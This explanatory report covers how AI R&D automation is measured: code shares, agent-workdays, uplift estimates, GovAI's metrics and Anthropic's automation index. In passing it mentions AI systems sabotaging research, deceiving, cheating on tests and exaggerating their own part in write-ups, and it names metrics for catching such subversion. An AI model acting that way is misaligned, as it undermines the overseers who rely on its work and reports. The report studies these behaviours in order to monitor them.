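# Measuring how much AI research and development is done by AI systems

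## What is being measured: work, speed and decisions

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of developing and improving AI systems. It includes choosing ideas, designing, running and analysing experiments, and researching safety. For most of the field's history, people did nearly all of this work. The companies that build the most capable models now give a growing share of it to agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do any amount of this work, from suggesting a hypothesis to running a whole project.

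AI companies are deliberately automating their own research. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, writes in *When AI builds itself* that the trend could end in recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic adds that it has not reached that point.

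*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, gives two main reasons to track how far AI R&D has been automated. Automation might speed up AI progress, which would bring forward both the benefits of AI and its most destructive capabilities. It might also leave people less able to understand and control the research, although AI tools could help them do so.

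### From an idea to a released model

Chan and colleagues split AI R&D into four stages: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Sparse attention, a sample task that Owen (2024) put to researchers in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, can illustrate these stages. It is a change to a training recipe, the mix of architecture, data and training steps that produces a model. Language models use attention to compare each piece of a text with the other pieces. Making every comparison takes a lot of computation on long texts, so sparse attention skips most of them, in the hope that the model performs nearly as well.

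Somebody first has to decide that this idea is worth trying ahead of others that need the same people and chips. A researcher or an agent then designs the experiment, which involves rewriting the attention code in an existing model, picking data for a further round of training, and choosing tests. Some tests use long documents, where the change should help, and others cover everything else, where it might do harm. There is more than one way to skip comparisons, so the design soon splits into several versions. One of Owen's interviewees had spent at least a month on different variants of sparse attention.

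Running the experiments can be as simple as starting a script, or it can mean spreading the job over many machines and watching for faults. Analysis includes interpreting the results as well as reading the score. Another interviewee gave the example of an agent that reports failure, which could mean that the architecture doesn't work or that the agent made a mistake. The answer determines whether the idea is dropped or tried again.

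A method that works on a small model may not work on a large one, because some methods behave differently at scale. In OpenAI's description of the remaining steps, researchers build infrastructure to test the improvement at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate the successful ideas into a core training run. That run periodically saves the model's state as a checkpoint, from which further training can start. Eventually someone chooses a candidate for release, and someone approves it.

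By then the project has produced many model variants, which are candidate versions of a model, such as checkpoints or the products of different training recipes. A selection decision keeps some variants or research directions and drops others. The sparse-attention project needs a selection decision at the outset, to choose this idea over others, and again after the small experiments, before the core run and before release.

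Choosing among variants requires deciding what counts as better, whereas producing one means meeting a specification, and anyone can check whether the code runs and the training finishes. Suppose one variant needs much less compute on long documents but is slightly worse at arithmetic, while another keeps all its skills but tries more often to cheat on its tests. A score can settle the choice only if someone has already decided how to weigh these differences. The choice has lasting effects because the next recipe builds on the chosen variant. It is also quick. A month of coding may end in a one-hour meeting, so a measure that counts hours or lines of code would give the decision little weight.

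AI systems could also make these choices. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and others in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard tests), in some cases more accurately than human experts. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a list of more than sixty research tasks, includes deciding whether to scale up a training recipe as a separate task. It tries to divide such matters of "taste" especially finely because people disagree about them.

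### Three quantities in one headline

The share of work is the proportion of AI R&D that AI systems perform. Acceleration is how much faster AI improves because AI systems take part in the research. The share of decisions is the proportion of choices, especially selection decisions, that AI systems make.

Press coverage makes measures of work, speed and decisions easy to confuse. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), an article on the news site Engadget, reports a share of work. "Leads" is a level on a rating scale, at which AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the output. A reader could easily take it to mean that Claude sets the direction of a quarter of the company's research.

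Work and speed come apart partly for reasons of arithmetic. If AI takes over a fraction *p* of the time a project needs, and does that part *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

One of Owen's interviewees thought that a model able to do the sparse-attention task would automate work that takes up 60% of the interviewee's time. A second thought it would save only hours or days in a project of several months. Even on the first estimate, and even if the model finished instantly, the remaining 40% would limit the speed-up to 2.5 times. This limit follows from Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. Anthropic reports running into the same kind of limit when its staff produced more code and human review of that code became a bottleneck.

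Chan and colleagues describe an extreme case in which AI does almost every task, but progress is still limited by one that only people can do, such as setting high-level research direction. AI's share of the work is then very high, but the acceleration may be slight. Once AI takes over the last task, progress could jump while AI's share rises by a few points. A milder version of this seems to have held at Anthropic in the summer of 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company credited Claude in its August risk report with a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, but did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

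Uplift, a measure between work and acceleration, is how much more a person or team gets done with AI than without it. Researchers disagree about how to convert one of these measures into another. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, argues that this implies an uplift of more than two if the code is as good as before, but not eight times as much research. Converting uplift into acceleration is even less certain. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that speeding up researchers' labour fivefold would double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed.

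Speed can also change while the share of work stays the same, for example when researchers get more computing power. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, and the company points out that its supply of compute had grown significantly, along with its use of agents. A large acceleration is also possible before AI's share of the work reaches 100%. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR accused Anthropic of missing this possibility. Acceleration therefore needs its own evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to provide it using inside access, though Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

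The share of decisions made by AI is even less precisely defined. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions (what to do) and Claude made most of the execution decisions (how to do it). The share of decisions therefore has to be reported as at least two numbers, since an AI system could make most of the execution decisions while people choose every goal. OpenAI states that its staff still choose the research priorities and which ideas to pursue, and still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

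OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced. This is weak evidence that people do the planning, because a plan takes few words whoever writes it. Anthropic describes direction-setting, which means deciding which questions to pursue and which experiments to run, as a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5%, a company whose AI systems do everything else has a work share of 95%. Handing over direction-setting too would raise the figure by only five points, even though it would be the largest possible change in who runs the research.

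The reverse also happened at OpenAI. On August 7, 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the company required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. In the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed. Anyone who tracked only total activity would have missed that a policy decision had changed which models the company was improving.

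### A share of what?

Any share needs a unit and a denominator. The Next Web's headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and one in The Decoder that put the figure at over 90% both refer to *When AI builds itself*, and neither is wrong. The 80% figure is Claude's share of the lines that Anthropic merged into its production code, as of May 2026. The figure of over 90% is an estimate by the company's leaders that also includes scripts and experimental code. The remainder is not all human work, since it includes lines that other software generated automatically.

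Counting tasks also requires a threshold for how much AI involvement counts. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports Anthropic's ratings for August 2026. AI led 26% of the measured work, at least "collaborated" on more than 90%, and did none of it fully autonomously. The share attributed to AI could therefore be 0%, 26% or over 90%, depending on the threshold.

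Measuring by hours gives a different share again. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, which puts agents at about 76% of all time worked. But an hour of agent runtime is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's labour, and nobody has published a way to convert one to the other. Measuring by cost would also give a different share, because in a project like the sparse-attention one, training runs may account for most of the spending whether a person or an agent starts them.

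AI's share of the work also depends on the total it is measured against, which changes as researchers fill the time that AI frees up. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on code and 10 on planning, and agents take over 24 of the coding hours. AI then does 60% of the work in the original week. If the researcher spends the 24 freed hours checking the agents' work and planning more experiments, the total rises to 64 hours and AI's share falls to 37.5%, although the agents are doing the same work as before. OpenAI expects this kind of shift, with the least automatable tasks taking up more and more of researchers' effort.

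Other changes push the figure up. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors at Anthropic, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have done it otherwise. If this counts as four years of AI labour, AI's measured share rises a lot, although no person gave up a task. Some tasks may also disappear. Epoch AI suggests, for example, that AI systems may not need to write each other summary memos. It also concedes that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like present-day research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

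### From interviews to company figures

There was little to count in 2024, so Owen, at Epoch AI, interviewed eight researchers from industry, nonprofit and academic labs, with funding from the UK AI Safety Institute. They described research as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, but these seemed to take little of a project's time. Coding and debugging took far more, even for senior people.

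The eight interviewees disagreed about the next five years. Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate half or more of their work, based on how they said they spend their time. Two expected only modest help, and one interviewee called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four fell in between. All eight expected automation to come mainly from engineering. After seeing sample tests such as the sparse-attention task, six said that a system able to pass them would automate a substantial fraction of researchers' hours, and six doubted that AI would pass them soon.

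Eight people are too few to say much about the field, but the forecasts have been clearly tested. Within two years Anthropic was reporting that Claude could match or outperform skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment, so the optimists were proved right early. The observation about time matters more for measurement. If engineering is the slow part of research and the vital part is quick, any measure of AI's share that is weighted by time or volume will mostly reflect its share of the engineering.

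*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report published in January 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the existing evidence as insufficient and almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Chan and colleagues published their proposed metrics in March, and Epoch AI published its task list in June. Companies began publishing figures in quantity around the middle of the year, first Anthropic and then, in September, both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to sort what agents do, and Anthropic used Epoch AI's rating scale. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reported AI's share of R&D separately from the company's oversight of agents and its allocation of compute.

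### GovAI's fourteen metrics

The GovAI paper by Chan and colleagues is still the broadest plan for what a company could measure. It groups its 14 metrics by how someone would collect the data.

| Kind | Metric | What it records | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1. AI R&D evaluations | AI scores on research tasks, such as replicating papers | Work AI could do |
| Experimental | 2. Comparison trials | Results of AI alone, people alone, and people with AI | Work AI could do |
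| Experimental | 3. Oversight red-teaming | How often safeguards catch an AI system under orders to sabotage research | Oversight |
| Experimental | 4. Misalignment evaluations | Tendencies towards sabotage, deception or cheating on tests | Oversight |
| Experimental | 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Speed |
| Survey | 6. Staff views | Researchers' own estimates of their AI use and gains | Work and uplift |
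| Survey | 7. High-stakes decisions | The part AI plays in choices about training runs, compute and deployment | Decisions |
| Operational | 8. Time allocation | How researchers' hours divide among activities | Work |
| Operational | 9. Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-made output, by level of review | Oversight |
| Operational | 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research | Oversight |
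| Organizational | 11. Headcount | Number, seniority and performance spread of researchers | Work |
| Organizational | 12. Compute distribution | Computing power by activity, including internal agents | Work |
| Organizational | 13. Capital share | Compute spending as a percentage of all R&D spending | Work |
| Organizational | 14. Permission lists | Actions AI may take, and the human approval each requires | Decisions |

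So many of the rows cover oversight because Chan and colleagues care about what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They also want companies to interpret the metrics together. For example, more AI involvement in high-stakes decisions would worry them most if defects in AI-made output were also rising.

Only two of the fourteen metrics deal directly with decisions. The survey on high-stakes decisions (metric 7) would ask, for instance, whether AI drew up the options people chose from, or made recommendations that people adopted with little change. Chan and colleagues rate its feasibility as low to moderate and its sensitivity as high, since the answers reveal a company's strategy. That may be partly why companies publish figures on lines of code instead.

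Timing also limits the metrics. A leading indicator moves before the thing it tracks, and a lagging indicator moves afterwards. Chan and colleagues count performance on research benchmarks as leading, because a system has to be capable of a task before a company can delegate it, but they consider benchmark scores an imprecise guide to real automation. Many of their other metrics are lagging. They capture automation that has already happened, so by the time a worrying trend appears there may be little room left to respond. Permission lists could be a leading indicator, because a company that follows its own rules has to grant an agent the right to launch a large training run before the agent launches one. But Chan and colleagues note that written permissions may not match practice, since staff can easily grant exceptions or approve requests without properly reviewing them.

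## Counts of code written and agents at work

Companies can report lines of code more easily than decisions because the lines are already recorded. Programmers keep their work in a version-control system, which stores each change as a commit, a set of edited lines with a date and an author. Teams merge approved changes into the shared codebase. The system records who submitted a change but not whether that person wrote it, so a company needs another way to tell which lines came from AI.

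### Crediting a line to AI

The simplest way to count code written by AI is to look for a tag on the commit. Claude Code, for example, normally adds a note naming Claude as co-author. The tag covers the whole commit, even if an engineer rewrote half of it, and code that an engineer copies from a chat window and commits by hand has no tag.

A code editor can log every AI suggestion a programmer accepts and every character the programmer types, so a company can work out what fraction of the characters came from AI. But the log still counts a suggestion if the programmer deletes it an hour after accepting it.

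In early 2026, the makers of the coding tool Cursor proposed Agent Trace, an open format that links ranges of lines in code to the conversation that produced them. It labels each range as human, AI, mixed or unknown, whereas a single published percentage has to count mixed and unknown lines as either human or AI. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that its attribution system has gaps, which would make its published share of AI-written code too low.

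The result also depends on when the company counts. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 lines over several attempts at a sparse-attention experiment. The engineer accepts 400 of them, deletes 150 after testing, and merges the other 250 along with 250 lines typed by hand. AI's share of the code is 80% when counted at generation, 62% at acceptance and 50% at merging.

### The published figures

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he put the figure at well over 30%, but described it as code that involved people accepting AI suggestions. Under this looser description, a change with one accepted suggestion might count in full, so the two figures may not be comparable. Both also cover all of Google, where most programmers do not work on AI R&D.

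Anthropic counts merged lines of code. Claude's share was a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code launched in February 2025 and had passed 80% by May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, puts the share above 90% by November.

Merged lines of code per engineer also rose, after staying flat from 2021 to 2024. They reached about 2.5 times the earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic applies the eightfold figure to its "typical engineer", but Kwa points out that it is a mean, calculated by dividing total code by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months. A few heavy users of agents could account for much of the rise.

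A later figure from Anthropic's securities filing is far higher. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's report on the filing, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The filing refers to code "contributed", while the earlier series refers to code merged, so the change of definition may explain part of the increase.

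### Replacing code and adding code

AI's share of code can be the same whether AI takes over people's work or adds to it. If a team used to write 100 lines a day and AI takes over 90 of them, AI's share is 90%, and the team produces the same software and saves most of its coding time. If people instead keep writing their 100 lines and AI adds 900 more, AI's share is also 90%, but nobody has saved any time and there are 900 extra lines to review.

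Combining Anthropic's figures for share and volume helps show which case is closer. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would have merged 800 in the second quarter of 2026. If Claude wrote 80% of them, 160 came from elsewhere, which is more than the engineer's total output two years before. Much of that remainder is probably code that other software generated, or Claude's code that the attribution system missed. People are unlikely to have been typing more than ever, since one employee reported not having written any code for about five months. Whatever the source of those 160 lines, most of Claude's lines are additions to what people used to produce.

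The same seems to be happening outside the AI companies. GitHub, the largest host of software projects, received about one billion commits in all of 2025. By mid-2026, it was receiving 275 million a week.

Some of the added code is valuable but may not have been worth people's time to write before. Epoch AI faced this problem when it estimated how long people would have needed to write the code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without AI. Some of that code would have been too much work to write by hand, so counting all the hours it would have taken overstates the productivity gain.

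### Kwa's estimate from the eightfold rise

Kwa tried to work out how much more research an eightfold rise in code implies. The calculation treats research as the product of two inputs, code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. The simplest version uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining inputs:

research output = code^*a* × other work^(1 − *a*)

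Here *a* is the fraction of their time that researchers spent coding before they had agents. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median answer from people Kwa asked, and assumes that AI doesn't help with their other work. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This might seem to ignore bottlenecks. If every experiment needs an hour of hard thought, extra code shouldn't help much. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with a more general formula, which adds a number called the elasticity of substitution (σ). When σ is low, code and other work are useful only together, like a left and a right shoe. When it is high, one can largely stand in for the other. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. Solving the equations for an eightfold rise in code gives these results:

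| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time spent coding, with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift barely changes whether code can replace researchers' other work or needs that work to be useful. If code needs other work, researchers cut back on coding, which leaves them a lot more time for everything else. They can then merge eight times as much code only if AI has made each hour of coding vastly more productive. If code can replace other work, they code nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to merge eight times as much.

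By the same reasoning, Kwa rules out a strict bottleneck. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers who had spent half their time coding could at most double their code and their other work, even if coding became instantaneous. They would have no reason to merge eight times as much code.

That step assumes that people don't produce code they don't need. A reader of Kwa's argument reversed it, saying that anyone who finds a tight bottleneck plausible should conclude that researchers are spending their time badly. Researchers have some reason to write unneeded code, because writing code with agents can be fun and code is easy to show to colleagues, although Anthropic says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write.

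The estimate is also sensitive to *a*. If coding was originally a third of the job, the simple formula gives an uplift of two, and a smaller share gives less than two. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about this number.

The objection with the most data behind it is that AI writes longer code. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, ten open-source developers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. They added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Adjusting for Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to a 4.4-fold one, and the uplift to 2.1.

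Nate Rush, who commented on Kwa's draft, suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of only 1.6. Some of the code also goes into products such as Claude Code, which earn money without necessarily advancing research.

Kwa replies that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when the volume was 2.5 times the old level. Newer models don't seem to write much wordier code, so most of the later growth must have another cause. Allowing for the objections, Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5. This is compatible with Anthropic's April 2026 statement that its overall progress had not doubled in speed, because research also needs computing power, which agents do not supply.

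The method works much less well for the 45-fold figure. The earlier uplift estimate hardly depended on σ only because the rise was close to eightfold, where Kwa notes that the method is most robust. With a 45-fold rise, the same equations give an uplift of 3.7 when σ is 0.5 and 12.2 when it is 2. The result depends almost entirely on how tight the bottlenecks are, which nobody has measured.

A better measure of useful code would help more than a better formula. One reader proposed giving AI systems large samples of human-written and AI-written code and having them delete every line the program doesn't need. Comparing how much of each sample was left would show how much of the growth in code is unnecessary lines.

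### Agent-workdays, spending and experiments

Anthropic's code share is above 90%, which makes it close to saturated, meaning too near its maximum to register further change. Counts of running agents have no maximum. OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by adding up the running time of all its agents, including subagents that other agents start, and dividing by eight hours. For August 2026, it reported 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, which equals 24.8 hours of agent time according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI says its researchers worked more total hours than its agents until June.

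OpenAI updated the figures on November 18 in *The jagged frontier*. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays (about 46 hours) per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which describes this as an elevenfold increase. For over two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. Running several agents at once is still unusual elsewhere. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that just over 10% of Codex users ran three or more at once at some point in a week.

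An average can hide a small group of very heavy users. By June 2026, the top 1% of daily Codex users at OpenAI were regularly generating more than 60 hours of agent work a day. Running time is also a poor guide to how much gets done. A model that finishes the same job in half the time adds half as many agent-workdays, so a better model can lower the count. OpenAI's researchers also increasingly use agents to monitor training runs, and monitoring can take many hours of agent time but involve very little work.

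Spending per researcher has risen faster than running time. The software developer Simon Willison describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth almost nothing in February, about $50 in April and $150 in June. By mid-August the median had passed $600, and the top tenth of users were each using more than $7,000 worth a day. The median reached $2,400 in October. This fits the estimate by Epoch AI's Emberson in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

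These amounts are what an outside customer would pay at list prices, and OpenAI's own costs may be quite different. A researcher who switches to a more expensive model also appears to use more AI, even if the amount of work stays the same.

Counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, avoids the problem of price. Johnston and colleagues report that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. But the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many, so part of the growth comes from agents spreading through the whole company and is not specific to AI research.

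Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026, according to the post on measurement that Pistillo and colleagues quote. They also cite Anthropic's remark that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If the 30,000 includes waiting sessions, only about 6,000 agents may be active at a given moment. OpenAI's figure is a rate per researcher, while Anthropic's is a total number of agents, so the two figures don't show which company relies on agents more.

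Experiments are closer to research than running time is, but they are just as hard to count consistently. OpenAI's record in August 2026 was for experiments per "active experimenter", which leaves out researchers who ran none. Experiments also vary widely in size. Testing ten variants of sparse attention on a small model may count as ten experiments, while training one large model for a month may count as one.

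OpenAI reports that posts in a main internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help have declined during 2026, and it knows of no other human-run channel that has taken up the traffic. One team stopped holding its office hours. The decline in posts is one of OpenAI's less prominent figures, but it is harder to inflate because agents cannot produce it just by running longer or writing more. Better infrastructure could also explain some of these changes.

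### Who chose what to build

All of these counts would be the same whether people or AI systems made the choices. A ten-line script that kept the highest-scoring checkpoint would make a selection decision that a person would otherwise make, but it would add only ten lines to the count of code written.

In an open-ended safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked for a combined 800 hours, or 100 agent-workdays, and designed every experiment. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the count of agent-workdays would have been the same if another AI system had done both.

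OpenAI had to interview its researchers to find out where ideas came from. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers interviewed credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

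## Ratings of individual research tasks

To rate research tasks, someone lists the tasks that make up AI R&D and judges how much of each one AI does. Choosing an idea and writing code are rated separately, so when agents write more code, only the rating for writing code goes up. This method is a compromise between counting and interviewing. Interviews can trace a few ideas back to the people or agents who had them, but they are too slow to cover everything a research organisation does.

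### Epoch AI's task list

Economists have long tracked automation this way. Their standard tool in the United States is O\*NET, a database of the tasks and skills that about 1,000 jobs require. They have used it to estimate how many American workers have jobs that language models could heavily affect, and to forecast AI's effect on economic growth.

Epoch AI wanted a similar list for AI research, partly because forecasters otherwise tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. It found O\*NET too coarse. The closest match to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", an occupation with 15 listed tasks, one of which is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Nearly everything in the sparse-attention project fits that description, from choosing the idea to restarting a crashed job. An AI system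 that could only restart jobs and one that could run the whole project would both automate part of the same task.

Epoch AI drew up its own list from a literature review and brainstorming. It has six categories, which OpenAI summarises as follows:

- **Decide:** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- **Design:** research ideas and engineering specifications
- **Build:** code and datasets
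- **Run:** training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users
- **Analyze:** experiments, models, deployments and outside work
- **Communicate:** findings, feedback, status and decisions

The categories have subcategories, which together contain the sixty-odd tasks. The "Run" category, for example, has three subcategories: monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the systems that serve models reliable. Monitoring covers watching runs in progress, catching problems as they emerge, and getting runs back on course.

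Epoch AI considered sorting tasks by stage of training instead, but writing experiment code would then have appeared under every stage. It split a task in two when AI would plausibly take over the parts at very different times. Any count of the tasks in a category therefore depends partly on guesses about when AI will take them over.

### The six automation levels

Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far it thought current AI systems automated the task. Anthropic uses the same scale and calls the levels AL0 to AL5, where AL stands for "automation level". The last column of this table gives a hypothetical example of each level for a single task, looking after the training run of a sparse-attention variant.

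| Level | What it means | Looking after a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0: not used | AI adds nothing | A researcher reads the charts and restarts failed jobs |
| AL1: marginal | AI is occasionally convenient but doesn't change how the work gets done | The researcher asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2: assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | An AI tool summarises the logs and suggests a cause, which the researcher checks before writing a fix |
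| AL3: collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the calls and joins the pieces together | An agent finds the fault and writes the fix, and the researcher decides which checkpoint to restart from |
| AL4: leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The researcher asks an agent to keep the run healthy over the weekend, looks in occasionally and approves its changes |
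| AL5: autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement | An agent looks after every new run, and nobody checks its repairs |

The scale measures both how much of the work AI does and how closely people supervise it. The lower levels differ mainly in the amount of work, while AL4 and AL5 differ mainly in supervision. A company could move a task from AL4 to AL5 by no longer checking the results, even if the model stayed the same. A company that requires a person to approve everything will never report work at AL5, however capable its agents are.

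The levels are also only ranks. AL4 isn't twice as much automation as AL2, so an average level would be hard to interpret. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective and suggests companies could improve on them with internal benchmarks.

### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic applied the scale to its own research in the R&D Automation Index, which it published in September 2026. The index is meant to measure how the company makes its models, using a method that other developers could copy. Most published evaluations instead test what a finished model can do.

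Anthropic started with its records from July 2026, including internal documents and workplace chat messages on Slack. According to IT之家, it drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from them and sorted these into a tree with 542 nodes, which range from broad areas of work to narrower divisions within them. The 378 nodes at the ends of the branches, called leaf categories, are the most specific and contain an average of about 40 tasks each. Anthropic's tree has about six times as many leaf categories as Epoch AI's list has tasks.

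Claude then investigated how the company carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. To turn the ratings into a percentage of all AI R&D, the company also had to weight each one.

The 26% for August 2026 is the share of work rated AL4, or "AI-led". In February, it had been below 1%.

In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, with at least 64% at exactly AL3 and none at AL5. In most of Anthropic's research, AI was doing large pieces of the work while a person directed it closely and put the pieces together. The AI-led share also has far more room to rise than Claude's share of merged code.

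### Claude as judge

Claude does much of the work the index covers, investigates how that work gets done, and rates it. Using a separate Claude model as the judge helps only a little, because the two models probably share many blind spots.

The judge will rate a task too high if it relies on write-ups in which agents exaggerate their own part, and too low if it relies on Slack messages in which researchers mostly discuss their own contributions.

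Even a modest error could matter, because so much of the work is just below the AI-led threshold. Suppose 20% of the work is really at AL4 and 70% at AL3, and the judge wrongly rates one in ten of the AL3 tasks as AL4. The published AI-led share would be 27%, and about a quarter of that share would be misrated AL3 work.

Anthropic reported an AI-led share of less than 1% for February, which is somewhat reassuring. If the judge had been wrongly rating one AL3 task in ten as AI-led that month, the share would have reached 1% as soon as a tenth of the work was at AL3. This argument only works if the same judge rated both months from equally good records.

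A better check would be to ask the people who did the work to rate a random sample of it. Four hundred tasks would be enough to estimate a share of 26% to within about four percentage points. Park (2026) writes in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, that to verify the index, outsiders would need a common method across companies and a check on the judge by a third party or another company's model. Another company's model would probably be less biased towards Claude, but it could still misread the same ambiguous records.

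### What written records leave out

Setting research directions takes little time and may leave few written records, so a sample of those records will tend to underrepresent it. If people still do most of this work, the AI-led share will look too high.

The records can also miss full automation. Once an agent looks after training runs without any help, researchers have little reason to post about them. The tasks most likely to be at AL5 may therefore be the least likely to enter the sample, which makes the finding that no work is fully autonomous less certain. Agents that post frequent updates would have the opposite effect, because AI's work would make up more of the sample.

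Comparing February with July raises another problem because the task list comes from July, when researchers were doing tasks that hardly anyone had bothered with before agents reduced the effort required. If Anthropic rated February's work against that list, it measured how the company's way of doing July's tasks had changed, rather than AI's share of the work people were doing in February.

Economists face the same choice when they measure inflation. They can price the goods people bought at the start of the period or at the end, and the two baskets give different answers. A task list from July gives more weight to tasks that became common because AI could do them, which probably makes the rise since February look steeper.

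### Equal and unequal weights

News reports describe the 26% as a share of "work", which could mean a share of categories, sampled tasks or hours. If each of the 378 leaf categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them, and choosing the next core training run could count as much as formatting a table of results.

The choice can make a large difference. Imagine a team with four categories of work that take up 100 hours a week:

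| Category | Hours per week | AI-led share if AI leads only this category: equal weights | Weighted by hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which variants to scale up | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Designing experiments | 15 | 25% | 15% |
| Writing experiment code | 50 | 25% | 50% |
| Monitoring runs | 30 | 25% | 30% |

With equal weights, the score is 25% whether AI leads the coding or chooses the variants. Weighting by hours gives the four cases different scores, but the lowest goes to the team that has handed the choice of variants to AI.

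With equal weights, the score also depends on how finely the list divides the work. If choosing variants were split into four entries, the table would have seven rows, and a team whose AI leads only monitoring would drop from 25% to 14% without changing anything it does. A simple count of Epoch AI's tasks would give extra weight to matters of taste, because its list divides them finely.

No weighting is neutral, because hours measure effort, and selection decisions matter for their effects rather than the effort they take. Publishing the index with two or three sets of weights would at least show how much the 26% figure depends on the weights.

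### From under 1% to 26%

A rise from 1% to 26% in six months could come from steady progress rather than explosive growth. The index counts a task as AI-led only once it moves from AL3 to AL4. If many tasks approach AL4 together, few reach it at first, and then many do within a short time.

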